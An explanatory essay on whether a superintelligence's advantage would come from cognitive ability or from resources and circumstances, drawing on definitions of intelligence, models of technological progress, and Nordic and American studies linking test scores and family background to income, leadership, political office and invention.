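# Does superintelligence confer advantage through intelligence itself or through environment and opportunity?

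## What does it mean for advantage to come from circumstances rather than intelligence?

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that would greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom and excludes a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. Many people who write about the future of AI expect a superintelligence to gain more wealth and influence than any human has had, because they think humans gained theirs through intelligence.

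Sceptics reply that thinking is only part of how humans gained their advantage. A gifted child in a poor village and an average child in a banking family have different prospects because their circumstances differ. Circumstances here are the wealth, social position, place, contacts and permissions a person has. The sceptics argue that if these decide so much among people, they should also decide a good deal for a machine and for anyone who hopes to profit from one. Testing this argument requires defining "intelligence" and "mainly", and specifying which conclusion is meant, because people use the same argument for three different ones.

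### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The writer Magnus Vinding separates two meanings of intelligence. "Intelligence 1" is individual cognitive ability, the skill at reasoning, learning and solving problems that intelligence tests try to measure. "Intelligence 2" is the ability to achieve goals by any means, including tools, money and other people's help. Hardly anyone disputes that cognitive ability is part of goal-achieving ability, since reasoning well helps with most goals, but people disagree about how large a part it is. Sending a spacecraft to the moon, for example, takes excellent engineers, but also launch pads, factories, a budget and many colleagues.

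Power is closely related to the ability to achieve goals. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, define it as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think people who want to know how AI will affect the world should study power rather than intelligence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that in everyday use "power" can mean either the ability to bring about what one wants or the ability to bring about a wide range of things, whatever one happens to want. A monk with few desires may have the first kind of power, and a prime minister whose plans keep failing may have the second. Money, energy and computing capacity mostly add to the second kind, because they are useful for almost any purpose.

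Cognitive ability can at least be measured. Psychologists set the IQ scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. About two thirds of people then score between 85 and 115 (lecture slides, *KOGPSY session2*). An IQ is therefore a position within a population, not an amount of anything, which is a serious defect when measuring machines. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, rejected IQ as a measure for AI because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. An "IQ of 1,000" is meaningless because it would lie sixty standard deviations above the human average, while the highest scorer among eight billion people should lie only a little more than six above it.

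Test scores also partly reflect the circumstances that people want to compare them with. Most standard tests measure what someone knows and can solve today, so, as Legg and Hutter note, a person with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may score badly. Comparisons that use these scores to separate ability from background therefore count some of the effect of background as ability.

It is unclear whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, which makes "how intelligent is it?" a poor question. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, from 2018, argues that Bostrom shifts between three notions of intelligence: the ability to do most things human minds can do, a quantity on a single scale, and skill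 at prediction and planning. On this reading, his case for rapid self-improvement starts with the broad set of human abilities, which includes designing AI, and ends with a single quantity that feeds its own growth. The criticism has some force, though an AI could presumably improve several abilities at once without a single quantity underlying them. All three notions describe cognitive ability, and none includes resources such as money.

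### When the definition decides the answer

Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and distilled them into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". People often shorten this to "the ability to achieve your goals". Under the shorter definition, an inheritance, an army or a famous surname is part of its owner's intelligence if it helps the owner achieve goals. The most successful person is then by definition the most intelligent, a ranking that Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, reduces to absurdity with the examples of Stalin and Donald Trump. The claim that circumstances matter more than intelligence becomes false whatever the facts, because every circumstance that helps counts as intelligence. A superintelligence sealed in a computer with no connection to the outside also becomes a contradiction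 in terms, although it is one of the cases people most want to discuss.

Legg and Hutter's full definition avoids this. In their formal version an agent, π, acts in an environment, μ, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The agent's score there is the total reward it can expect,

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …],

with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of these scores over all the environments that a computer could simulate,

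Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so that simple environments count for more. Under this formula an heir who prospers on the family estate gets credit for one environment out of a vast number. The estate belongs to μ. The heir's intelligence is what would remain after a move to thousands of other places, and it makes sense again to ask how much of a result came from the agent and how much from where it stood. A journal paper called *Defining Intelligence* arrives at a similar place by another road: it ties intelligence to completing novel goals, but only through perception and thought or, for machines, computation. Money drops out.

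*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who found that scholars who disagreed about "probability" were using the word for both the degree to which evidence supports a belief and how often something happens in the long run. Carnap concluded that no broader concept covered both, and that anyone who didn't specify which they meant would run into difficulties. "Intelligence" is ambiguous in much the same way. Below, it means cognitive ability unless the sentence mentions goals.

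### Three claims that people run together

One claim about people is that circumstances do more than cognitive ability to determine who ends up with money and power. In principle, there is plenty of evidence to test it. Researchers can follow people from a test in childhood to an income in middle age and see whether the score or the parents' wealth predicts that income better. They can also study cases where opportunity changed for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a lottery for school places, so that later differences between winners and losers can be attributed to the opportunity. The claim would be hard to defend if people with equal scores ended up in similar positions regardless of their parents' wealth.

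Another claim is that an AI's own power would depend mainly on its circumstances, meaning what equipment it can control, whose money it can spend and what people permit it to do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers one reason to believe this, which is that extra reasoning ability brings diminishing returns in the real world because there is a limited supply of reliable information to reason from. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that building things takes time and energy however good the design. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) briefly states the opposing view, that big gaps in cognitive ability have gone with big gaps in the ability to shape the environment.

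No one can observe a superintelligence, so the evidence has to come indirectly from human history, economic models, and present AI systems. With present systems, researchers can usefully compare what happens when a more able model replaces a less able one with the same tools, budget and permissions, and what happens when the same model gets wider permissions. The most informative result would be an AI that started with little and used its ability to acquire the money, trust and equipment it lacked, because circumstances that an agent can readily obtain for itself constrain it only weakly.

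Intelligence and circumstances are also harder to separate in AI than in people, because better circumstances can make an AI more intelligent. Inheriting a fortune does not do this for a person. According to *All Watched Over* (2026), the way to make AI more intelligent is to add computing capacity, data and electrical power. Better algorithms also help, but a bigger data centre can make an AI more able or allow many copies of it to run.

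The remaining claim is that people's gains from AI would depend mainly on what they already have, whether that is capital, skill, customers or access to the best systems. Experiments that give the same AI tool to people of different skill bear directly on this claim, as do figures on how national income divides between workers and owners. The claim would look wrong if people who began with the least gained as much as everyone else from the same tool and kept those gains as the tool spread.

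These claims are independent, so one can be true while another is false. Suppose a superintelligence can overcome almost any obstacle and obeys whoever owns it. Circumstances then barely limit the machine, but they almost entirely determine who benefits from it. Or suppose slow laboratories and scarce electricity still limit AI, but it is cheap and open to all. Circumstances then limit the machine a great deal, but its benefits may still spread widely. We cannot determine which of these cases is true from evidence that rich children out-earn clever ones.

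### Three senses of "mainly"

Suppose two equally able programmers, Ruth and Tom, each start a company, but only Ruth has investors. Suppose also that a company's value is the founder's skill multiplied by the founder's capital. Both have a skill of 10. Ruth has 10 units of capital and Tom has 1, so her company is worth 100 and his is worth 10. Does success in this example come mainly from capital?

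If "mainly" means *explains more of the differences between people*, then circumstances explain all of the tenfold difference in value between Ruth's and Tom's companies, because the two founders are equally skilled. But among founders who all had the same investors, skill would explain everything. The answer therefore depends on which people are compared. Researchers usually start from a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. Its square gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent. A correlation does not show which quantity, if either, causes the other.

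The answer is different if "mainly" means *has the larger effect when changed*. Doubling either Tom's capital or his skill doubles the value of his company, so the two factors have equal effects, even though capital explained the whole gap. With real data, doubling a factor is often meaningless, as it is for IQ, so researchers tend to compare the effects of changing each factor by one standard deviation. That comparison is sensible for people but may be irrelevant for a superintelligence, because the proposal is to change cognitive ability by far more than it varies among humans.

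If "mainly" means *is indispensable*, the example gives yet another result, because the company is worthless without skill and also worthless without capital. Knowing that both are indispensable doesn't help Tom decide which he should try to get more of. Oxygen is also indispensable to making a fortune, but it doesn't explain why some fortunes are larger than others. Intelligence has a strong but limited claim to being the main source of advantage in this sense. *disentangling competence and intelligence* treats it as necessary but not sufficient for pursuing goals well, since a highly intelligent person may be too weak-willed to act on good judgement.

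Many bad arguments come from proving a claim in one of these senses and then using it in another. Even if wealth explains more of the differences in income than test scores do, it doesn't follow that an enormous increase in cognitive ability would achieve little. Similarly, showing that intelligence is indispensable doesn't show that more of it would achieve much.

The two companies also show that capital is a complement to skill, meaning that it makes skill more valuable. If each founder's skill rises from 10 to 11, Ruth's company gains 10 and Tom's gains only 1, because Ruth has more capital. This is the basic mechanism behind the worry that AI will favour those who already have resources, and it works even if everyone receives the same AI.

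A bottleneck is a scarce input that limits the result no matter how plentiful the other inputs are. If Tom's product needs servers he cannot afford, becoming a better programmer may not help him until he has them. Vinding applies the idea to AI in *When Machines Improve Machines*, arguing that if a million times as many agents suddenly began working on better software, hardware production and energy would soon limit their progress. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) identifies the bottleneck as experimental verification, the slow process of testing ideas against the world.

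### Vinding's two models of progress

Vinding thinks many disagreements about AI stem from two views of how progress happens. He presents them as opposite ends of a spectrum, with most opinions somewhere in between.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much of goal-achieving ability is cognitive ability? | A very large part | A rather modest part |
| How far does human cognitive ability hold back economic and technological growth? | It is by far the main bottleneck | It is one significant bottleneck among many |
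| How fast will machines overtake the human abilities that matter most for growth? | Quite suddenly, perhaps within weeks or months | Gradually, over many decades or even centuries |

In Model 1, human minds drive progress and tools assist them. Once AI surpasses people in enough cognitive abilities, the main limit on progress is gone, AI systems keep improving themselves, and the economy might double in months or weeks. In Model 2, people are one node in a network of tools that has been improving itself for centuries, with each generation of machines helping to make the next. Vinding observes that if combustion engines or telecommunications had been removed from the world of 1950, the economy would have shrunk, even though people would have been just as intelligent. In this model, better software speeds up growth only as far as the rest of the network allows, and growth continues roughly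 along its existing trend.

Vinding favours Model 2. He includes I. J. Good, Ray Solomonoff, Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Anna Salamon among those whose views mostly resemble Model 1, and Ramez Naam, Max More, Theodore Modis, Tim Tyler, Bryan Caplan and François Chollet among those closer to Model 2. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet, an AI researcher, summarising his own position as being that the environment, not the brain, is currently the bottleneck. Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler fit neither list, because they doubt that a single self-improving system will race ahead of everyone else, as in Model 2, but think it quite likely that AI will bring explosive growth, as in Model 1.

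Hanson and Drexler show that someone can accept some rows of the table without accepting the others. Someone could agree that cognitive ability is a modest part of goal-achieving ability and that bottlenecks are everywhere, and still expect very fast growth if AI and robots can build the factories, mines and power stations that are in short supply. Model 2's weakest row is its timetable, because AI has overtaken people at a wide range of cognitive tasks much faster than "many decades or even centuries" would suggest. The case for Model 2 now depends on the other rows, that is, on whether everything besides thinking remains scarce.

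Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, regard disputes of this sort as subjective and philosophical, with the parties disagreeing more about the history and future of technology in general than about any particular machine. That seems right about why people start out in one camp or the other, but it is less convincing as a reason to think they must stay there, because researchers can measure some of the quantities that determine how much a fixed gain in ability raises output when laboratories, energy or permissions do not grow with it.

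## Do the most intelligent people end up with the most money and power?

Schools and armies have given IQ-type tests to whole generations of young people, and tax offices later recorded what many of them earned. In almost every comparison, people with higher scores earn more on average, but the correlation is modest, and researchers disagree about how strong it is among the very highest earners.

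### Test scores against family background

The broadest comparison is a 2007 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies and is reprinted in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015). It included only studies that tested people when most of them were under 25 and recorded their education, occupation or income at least three years later, so a good career could not have produced the good score. Strenze also left out studies of a single employer, a single occupation or college students only, because people selected in the same way differ less in ability than people in general. That left 49 data sets with test scores, 36 of them American. In the best studies, people took the test before they were 19, and researchers recorded their success after they were 29.

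The table gives the pooled correlations, which Strenze adjusted upwards to allow for errors in the tests and in people's reports. Parental status is an index of the parents' education, occupation, and income or possessions.

| | Education | Occupation | Income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test score (best studies) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Parental status | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Parental income alone | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
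| School grades | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Test scores predict success slightly better than family background in every column. Strenze also compared the two within the same samples, which removes differences between studies. For occupation, the gap was statistically significant in 7 of 14 samples, and the test score was the better predictor in all seven. For income, it was significant in 5 of 12, and the test score was the better predictor in only two of those. So the strong version of the sceptic's claim, that test scores predict success merely because clever children tend to have rich parents, is wrong, since parental status should then be clearly the better predictor. Many studies have also found that test scores and family background each predict success after controlling for the other.

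If Maria has an IQ of 115 and Erik, who grew up in the same country at the same time, has an IQ of 100, a correlation of 0.23 between IQ and income means that Maria will out-earn Erik in about 57 of every 100 such pairs. This assumes that scores and incomes both follow a bell curve (for incomes, after a suitable rescaling). If Maria's IQ were 130, which only about one person in fifty reaches, she would out-earn him in 63. IQ has a much higher correlation with education, so a 15-point lead would put her ahead in education in about 68 pairs. If Maria and Erik differed by one standard deviation in parental status instead of IQ, the one with the better-placed parents would earn more in about 55 pairs.

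Neither advantage comes close to guaranteeing a high income. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in income and one of 0.18 for about 3 percent, so most of the variation lies outside both measures. Some of the rest is luck, but some comes from personality, health, or a preference for teaching over banking, so circumstances don't explain all of it.

Strenze's samples also come only from western countries, and most come from just one. They leave out children born in poor villages in poor countries, whose circumstances differ from Maria's far more than Erik's do. Adding such people would make circumstances look more important without changing anything about Maria or Erik. Strenze notes that the figures may also understate the importance of social background because they cover parents' schooling, jobs and income but not, for instance, the neighbourhood.

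Intelligence and family background also affect income at different stages of a career. Strenze found that the correlation between test scores and income was almost exactly zero among people in their early twenties, no doubt partly because many of the highest scorers were still studying. It rose to 0.27 among people in their early thirties and 0.31 in their late thirties, then fell somewhat. Ganzach (2011) found a similar pattern among Americans who had all left education after twelve years. Family background affected their wages only through starting pay, while intelligence mainly affected how fast their pay rose afterwards. People who argue from the careers of 25-year-olds will therefore tend to underestimate how much ability affects income.

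Correlations alone can't show why test scores and success are linked. Strenze describes three explanations. People with high scores may be better at solving problems at work and in life, a comfortable home may produce both the score and the career, or colleges and employers may select people by test results, so that a high score helps whatever it measures. The first two both seem to be partly true, since ability and background each still predict success when the other is taken into account. The third is harder to exclude in a country like the United States, where college admission has relied heavily on tests that closely resemble IQ tests. To the extent that it is true, part of the apparent advantage of intelligence comes from having a high score to show colleges and employers.

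### Income and wealth

Income is what a person earns in a year, and wealth is what the person owns. In 2007, Jay Zagorsky, a researcher at Ohio State University, compared how intelligence relates to each, using a survey that followed young Americans for 25 years. Macmillan's psychology textbook figure *Smart and rich?* gives a correlation of 0.30 between test scores and later income among 7,403 of them. But in Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), Zagorsky said, "Your IQ has really no relationship to your wealth." The same piece reports that people of below-average intelligence were about as wealthy as higher scorers in similar circumstances, and that some extremely intelligent people had got into financial difficulty.

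That sentence goes further than the comparison behind it justifies. The comparison is between people "in similar circumstances", and intelligence helps people get some of those circumstances. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports some of Zagorsky's estimates. Beyond a certain point, each extra year of schooling was associated with more than $2,200 in additional net worth, and divorce was associated with a loss of more than $28,000. Test scores are strongly related to years of schooling, so comparing people with the same schooling removes one of the main routes by which a high score could lead to wealth. It is not very surprising that little of the relationship between scores and wealth remains.

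Even so, Zagorsky's result suggests that clever people aren't noticeably better at holding on to money once they have it, although reasoning seems like it should help with saving and investing. Zagorsky suspected that patience, tolerance of risk and resistance to social pressure mattered more, along with luck, timing and parents. The richest 1 percent of the 7,403 people surveyed is only 74 people, though, so the survey can't tell us much about great fortunes.

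### The Swedish plateau

Studying the people at the top properly requires records on an entire population. The Nordic countries have such records because their armies tested nearly every young man for decades, and the results can be linked to tax data. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) uses Swedish records on about 59,000 men. It compares the men's cognitive test scores at conscription across levels of pay, using each man's average wage over the eleven years around age forty.

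Better-paid men had higher scores over most of the income range. Above about €60,000 a year, the average score stopped rising, at an IQ of roughly 115, one standard deviation above the population average. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Keuschnigg and colleagues found a similar but weaker levelling-off for occupational prestige. Linköping University (2023) lists accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament as groups whose differences in prestige were unrelated to cognitive ability. Bol and the other researchers suspected luck and family connections. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), luck "probably plays a major role here", together with the social environment into which someone was born.

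This result, which was popular with newspapers, is easy to misread. Only about one man in six scores more than one standard deviation above average, so that score is not mediocre. The result also describes how able well-paid people are, which doesn't tell us how well paid able people are. Suppose a firm has ten very able employees and a hundred fairly able ones, and promotes half of the first group but only a tenth of the second. It then promotes five very able people and ten fairly able ones. The average ability of those promoted is unimpressive, even though the very able employees were five times as likely to be promoted.

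### Finland and Norway disagree

In *Steeper at the Top*, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) studied the same question in the two neighbouring countries and found that average ability rose fastest near the top of the earnings distribution instead of levelling off. Cowen (2024) quotes their main figures in *IQ matters more at the very top*, based on more than 350,000 men in each country. The top 1 percent of earners scored on average one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1 percent.

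*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an earlier draft that uses only the Finnish records, found that average ability was roughly the same throughout the bottom 40 percent of earners and rose from there. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average ability rank of about 60 out of 100, compared with about 68 at the 90th percentile and 80 in the top 1 percent. Average earnings also rose across the whole range of ability, again somewhat faster at the top. The draft also cites a study of Finnish patents in which about 7 percent of men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of men with below-median scores.

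Individual Finns varied a great deal around these averages. About a quarter of the men at the 80th percentile of earnings had higher scores than the typical man at the 98th, and slightly more than a quarter of those down at the 10th percentile outscored the typical man at the 80th. The army's nine-point scale puts only the best 4 percent or so in its top category, and 29 percent of the top earners belonged to it. If the category really held 4 percent of men, its members were about seven times as likely as the average man to reach the top 1 percent of earners. But seven times 1 percent is still only 7 percent, so more than nine in ten of the ablest men did not get there. (Scores drifted upwards over the years and the category grew, so the true advantage was probably smaller than sevenfold.)

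The two camps agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that the top 1 percent of earners score about one standard deviation above ordinary men, but they disagree about how average scores change as income rises. In Sweden the average rises early and then levels off, while in Finland and Norway it rises late and steeply.

The steep curve also doesn't require anything special to happen at the top. If ability and earnings both followed bell curves with a constant correlation of 0.4, men at the 80th percentile of earnings would average 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in ability, men at the 90th percentile 0.5, and the top 1 percent about 1.1. A graph of these averages against percentiles bends upwards because neighbouring percentiles lie further apart in earnings towards the top. On this reading, the ordinary link between ability and pay in Finland and Norway continues to the top,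 and "IQ matters more at the very top" overstates the finding. One Finnish finding does support the stronger reading. Among men in the lower half of the earnings distribution, the middle half of ability scores spanned about 1.5 standard deviations, but at the top it spanned only 0.9, which a constant correlation doesn't predict. Part of that narrowing may come from the test, because very able men cannot score above its ceiling.

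Sweden is therefore the case that needs explaining. Terviö went through the candidates and called the difference a mystery.

The small number of top earners does not explain the Swedish plateau. The top 1 percent of the sample is only about 590 men, but that is enough to fix their average score to within a tenth of a standard deviation. Chance could explain the slight dip at the very top, but hardly a plateau across the best-paid tenth of men. Age does not explain the plateau either. *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), a blog post about the Swedish study, suggests that the men had not yet reached their best-paid years, but Terviö measured Finnish earnings over the same ages, 35 to 45, and found no plateau. The Finnish statistics office replaces each wage in the top 1 percent with the median for that group, but this would tend to flatten the Finnish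 curve, so it does not explain why Finland shows no plateau.

Other differences are harder to dismiss. The Swedish sample consists of men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, whereas Terviö included everyone born in certain years. Business owners can often take their rewards as dividends or rising share values instead of wages, and if the most able Swedes did so more than the most able Finns, they would rank lower by wages in Sweden. Terviö found that leaving out entrepreneurs' earnings made little difference in Finland, but that result doesn't cover capital income in Sweden. Effort on the test may also have differed. Swedes took it before military service began and Finns during the first weeks of service, so perhaps more of the Swedes who later earned a great deal didn't try hard. This would explain the results only if future top earners tried less hard than the men just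 below them in Sweden but not in Finland.

The Swedish economy may also really pick its top earners differently, though Terviö could think of no mechanism that would make it do so. The results from two countries with much larger samples agree, so the Swedish plateau is a weak basis for a general law that above some level, more intelligence stops raising earnings. The plateau may well be real in Sweden.

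Pay can also rise across a whole industry without a matching rise in ability. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must* used Swedish conscription scores and American data to study why wages in finance had risen so much. It found no sign that banks were hiring more talented people, either on average or at the top, and a change in what employers pay for talent could not explain the rise either. Finance workers apparently earned a growing premium because of where they worked.

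### How luck can put the less able on top

Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected the plateau they found, partly because of a theoretical argument from 2012. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu had used two mathematical models to show that the highest performers can be less skilled, on average, than those in the tier below them. This is a stronger claim than that luck matters. Ordinary luck weakens the link between skill and success, but we would still expect the most successful person to be the most likely to be the most skilled.

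The Doctor Will See You Now describes their first model as a game in which five million simulated players each play fifty rounds, and each round ends in success or failure. Before the game starts, every player draws one number for skill and another for dependence, which is how strongly the result of one round affects the next. Each result makes the same result more likely in the next round, much as a first bestseller helps an author sell a second book.

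A small version with invented numbers shows how this turns the ranking upside down. Let a player's chance of winning a round be

(1 − w) × skill + w × (result of the previous round),

where w is the dependence and the previous result counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In the first round only skill counts. Anna is very good and her rounds are independent: her skill is 0.9 and w is 0, so she wins each round with a chance of 90 percent. Ben is average, with a skill of 0.5, but his w is 0.9. After a win, his chance of winning again is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1, or 95 percent. After a loss it is only 5 percent.

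Anna usually wins about 45 rounds. She wins exactly 45 about 18 percent of the time, and Ben does so about 1 percent of the time. If the game has equal numbers of Annas and Bens, more than nine in ten of the players with exactly 45 wins are Annas.

Anna has a one-in-ten chance of losing each round, so she wins all fifty about 0.5 percent of the time. Ben has a 50 percent chance of winning his first round and, as long as he keeps winning, a 95 percent chance of winning each round after that, so he wins all fifty about 4 percent of the time. Nearly nine in ten of the players with perfect records are therefore Bens, and anyone who hired the champion instead of the runner-up would probably get the worse player. In reality, average people are also far more common than brilliant ones, so the share of Bens at the top would be even higher.

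By the same arithmetic, most players who lose every round are average players who began with a loss and never recovered, so total failure is weak evidence of incompetence.

Denrell and Liu's second model drops the feedback and adds random noise to skill. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post that explains both models, reports a similar result when there is enough noise, with lucky people of moderate skill crowding out the rare people of great skill. But if skill and luck both follow bell curves, higher performance always indicates higher expected skill, though the link weakens as luck plays a larger part. The link can reverse only if extreme luck is more common than a bell curve allows, or if some competitors are exposed to more luck than others.

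*A normative theory of luck* describes a 1991 model that illustrates the second case. In a contest among a very large number of firms, the winner is likely to be the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average. Suppose one firm's results average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Each has about a 16 percent chance of a result above 2, but the second firm, despite its lower average, is nearly 200 times as likely to have one above 5.

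Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found in *When More Selection is Worse* that when performance is skill plus noise, repeatedly removing the weakest performers can raise the survivors' average skill at first and later lower it.

Whether the most successful people are also the most skilled therefore depends on whether skill alone is enough to reach the top. In chess it more or less is, since a grandmaster beats a lucky amateur almost every time, so the world champion is very likely among the best players. Skill alone often isn't enough in businesses where customers flock to whatever already sells. The model could explain a plateau and would fit the Swedish records well. But those records would fit other explanations equally well, for instance that top jobs reward charm or stamina, which the army's reasoning test doesn't measure. The Finnish and Norwegian results suggest that pay in those countries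 doesn't depend on self-reinforcing luck enough to produce the reversal.

Liu has since tested the idea on academic papers, using measures of both merit and success. According to *Decision making and problem solving in organizations*, Liu and Tsay compared how often other researchers cited papers with how academics judged the papers' impact. They found the widest gap between merit and success among moderately successful papers, not the most successful ones. A famous author or a tight network of colleagues could get a weaker paper many citations, but its lower quality then held it back. The highest recognition took both quality and an early start, so some good papers never gained recognition. For academic papers, then, the highest level of success was a better sign of merit than the level just below it, the opposite of the pattern in the 2012 models.

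### Chief executives

People who worry about superintelligence worry more about power than money. Small groups offer modest evidence about power. Strenze lists meta-analyses by other researchers in which intelligence correlates at 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group, 0.10 with popularity in the group and 0.07 with success in negotiation. The last figure is surprisingly low if one expects a superior mind to get whatever it wants by talking, though it comes from only five studies.

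The Swedish conscription records are again the best source on people who run large organisations. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer linked the test results of 1.3 million men to company registers and found about 26,000 who had served as chief executives. The army had measured each man's height and cognitive ability at 18, and a psychologist had interviewed him and graded his noncognitive ability, which covers traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

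The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) had higher cognitive ability than 83 percent of men. That is just under one standard deviation above average, about the same as the top earners in all three countries. He scored higher than 92 percent of men in the psychologist's interview, which measured noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74 percent. Adams and colleagues weighted each trait by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive, giving noncognitive ability 58 percent, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. By these weights, ten extra centimetres of height predicted about the same improvement in a man's chances of becoming a chief executive as nine extra IQ points.

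Combining the traits makes the executives look more exceptional. The median large-company chief executive scored higher than 95 percent of men on the weighted combination. But 5 percent of the men in the records is more than 60,000 people, and for every large-company chief executive, more than a hundred managers in lower positions had traits as good as the median executive's. Most of them presumably would have accepted the top job. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient.

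The gap is clearer in pay, where the median large-company chief executive out-earned 99.9 percent of the population. Chief executives of large companies earned about twelve times as much as people outside the high-skill professions, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues allowed for the three traits. By their calculation, the traits account for only about a tenth of the premium. Some of the rest may reward abilities that an army has no reason to test, such as judgement about a particular industry. The position itself may also explain a good deal of it, because a slightly better decision is worth far more in a company with billions in assets than in a corner shop, just as extra skill was worth more to Ruth's company than to Tom's.

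Family firms show the effect of narrower selection. Their chief executives who came from the family had about half a standard deviation less cognitive ability than chief executives of other companies, and the ranking was similar when Adams and colleagues accounted for company size. This is to be expected of heirs, but founders scored at most a tenth of a standard deviation higher than heirs, although many had built their companies from nothing. The founders' success was therefore mostly due to something other than a higher score on the army's reasoning test.

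### Politicians

Political office is a better test of whether intelligence leads to power than a chief executive's job, because nobody can simply inherit a seat in parliament. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses records on more than 200,000 Swedes who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won. The data include the same conscription scores for the men.

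Dal Bó and colleagues found that in Sweden, ability rose at every step from candidates who failed to win a council seat, to elected councillors, to mayors, to members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament were about as able as people in elite professions. Economic theory had given some reason to expect politics to attract less able people, since they would earn less elsewhere. Local offices matter too, because Swedish municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP and run its schools and elderly care.

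Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own siblings to test whether politicians are able merely because they come from privileged homes. Siblings share their parents, their parents' money and most of their parents' contacts, but the politicians were still more able. The researchers argue that this gap should not have appeared if parties had simply been giving seats to the children of the elite. Selecting for ability also didn't fill parliament with the children of the rich, since the politicians' parents closely matched the parents of the whole population in income and social class. Politicians from poorer families were further above their own class in ability than politicians from richer families were above theirs.

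This is the best evidence that ability can lead to power without the help of family wealth, but it comes from a country where conditions are unusually favourable. Swedish parties choose and rank the candidates, and public money pays for most campaigning. The vast majority of municipal candidates spent less than $600 on their own campaigns, and the party or a donor usually covered even that. A country where candidates must first raise large sums from their friends would probably choose differently among equally able people. Comparing siblings can't measure this difference, because siblings have much the same friends and the same family money. Measuring it requires cases where opportunities change while ability stays the same.

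## What happens when people's opportunities change but their ability does not?

We can't use correlations to work out how much ability matters compared with background, because each helps to produce the other. Able parents tend to earn more and to have able children, whether through genes or upbringing, so part of what looks like the effect of a comfortable home is an effect of ability. Homes also change ability. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Lundborg and others that, in Sweden, a mother's extra education raised her sons' cognitive ability.

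The usual remedy is to compare people with the same score, or people from similar homes, but both comparisons can mislead, and more data of the same kind won't fix them. Suppose Maria has an IQ of 115 but would have scored 107 if her parents had left school at fourteen. A researcher who compares her with other people who scored 115 counts those eight points as ability and underestimates what her home did for her. A researcher who compares her with people whose parents had the same education overestimates it, because her parents' education partly reflects abilities that she inherited.

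Better evidence comes from people with equal scores in very different places, and from lotteries and other accidents that change people's circumstances regardless of their ability.

### Inventors

Patents are a useful measure of success here because family influence does little to help someone get one. It helps more with getting positions such as a seat on a company board.

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patent records on 1.2 million inventors to tax records. Children of the richest 1 percent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. The researchers also had third-grade mathematics scores (age eight or nine) for pupils at New York City's public schools. According to a summary by Opportunity Insights, Chetty's research group at Harvard, high scorers were much more likely to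 become inventors, but only if they came from high-income families. Pupils from low-income families who scored in the top 5 percent were no more likely to become inventors than below-average pupils from affluent families.

Third-grade test scores account for less than a third of the gap in invention between rich and poor children, while eighth-grade scores account for about half. Poor children fall further behind as they go through school, so eighth-grade scores reflect more of the effects of home and teaching than third-grade scores do. The eighth-grade figure therefore doesn't mean that half the gap is due to ability.

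A third-grade mathematics test also leaves out much of what an inventor needs, such as curiosity, and rich and poor children with the same score might differ in those other traits. Bell and colleagues therefore looked at families who moved. Children who moved when young to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, and they tended to invent the same kinds of things as the people around them. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Girls who grew up near women who patented in a field were more likely to patent in that field, but having more male inventors nearby made no such difference.

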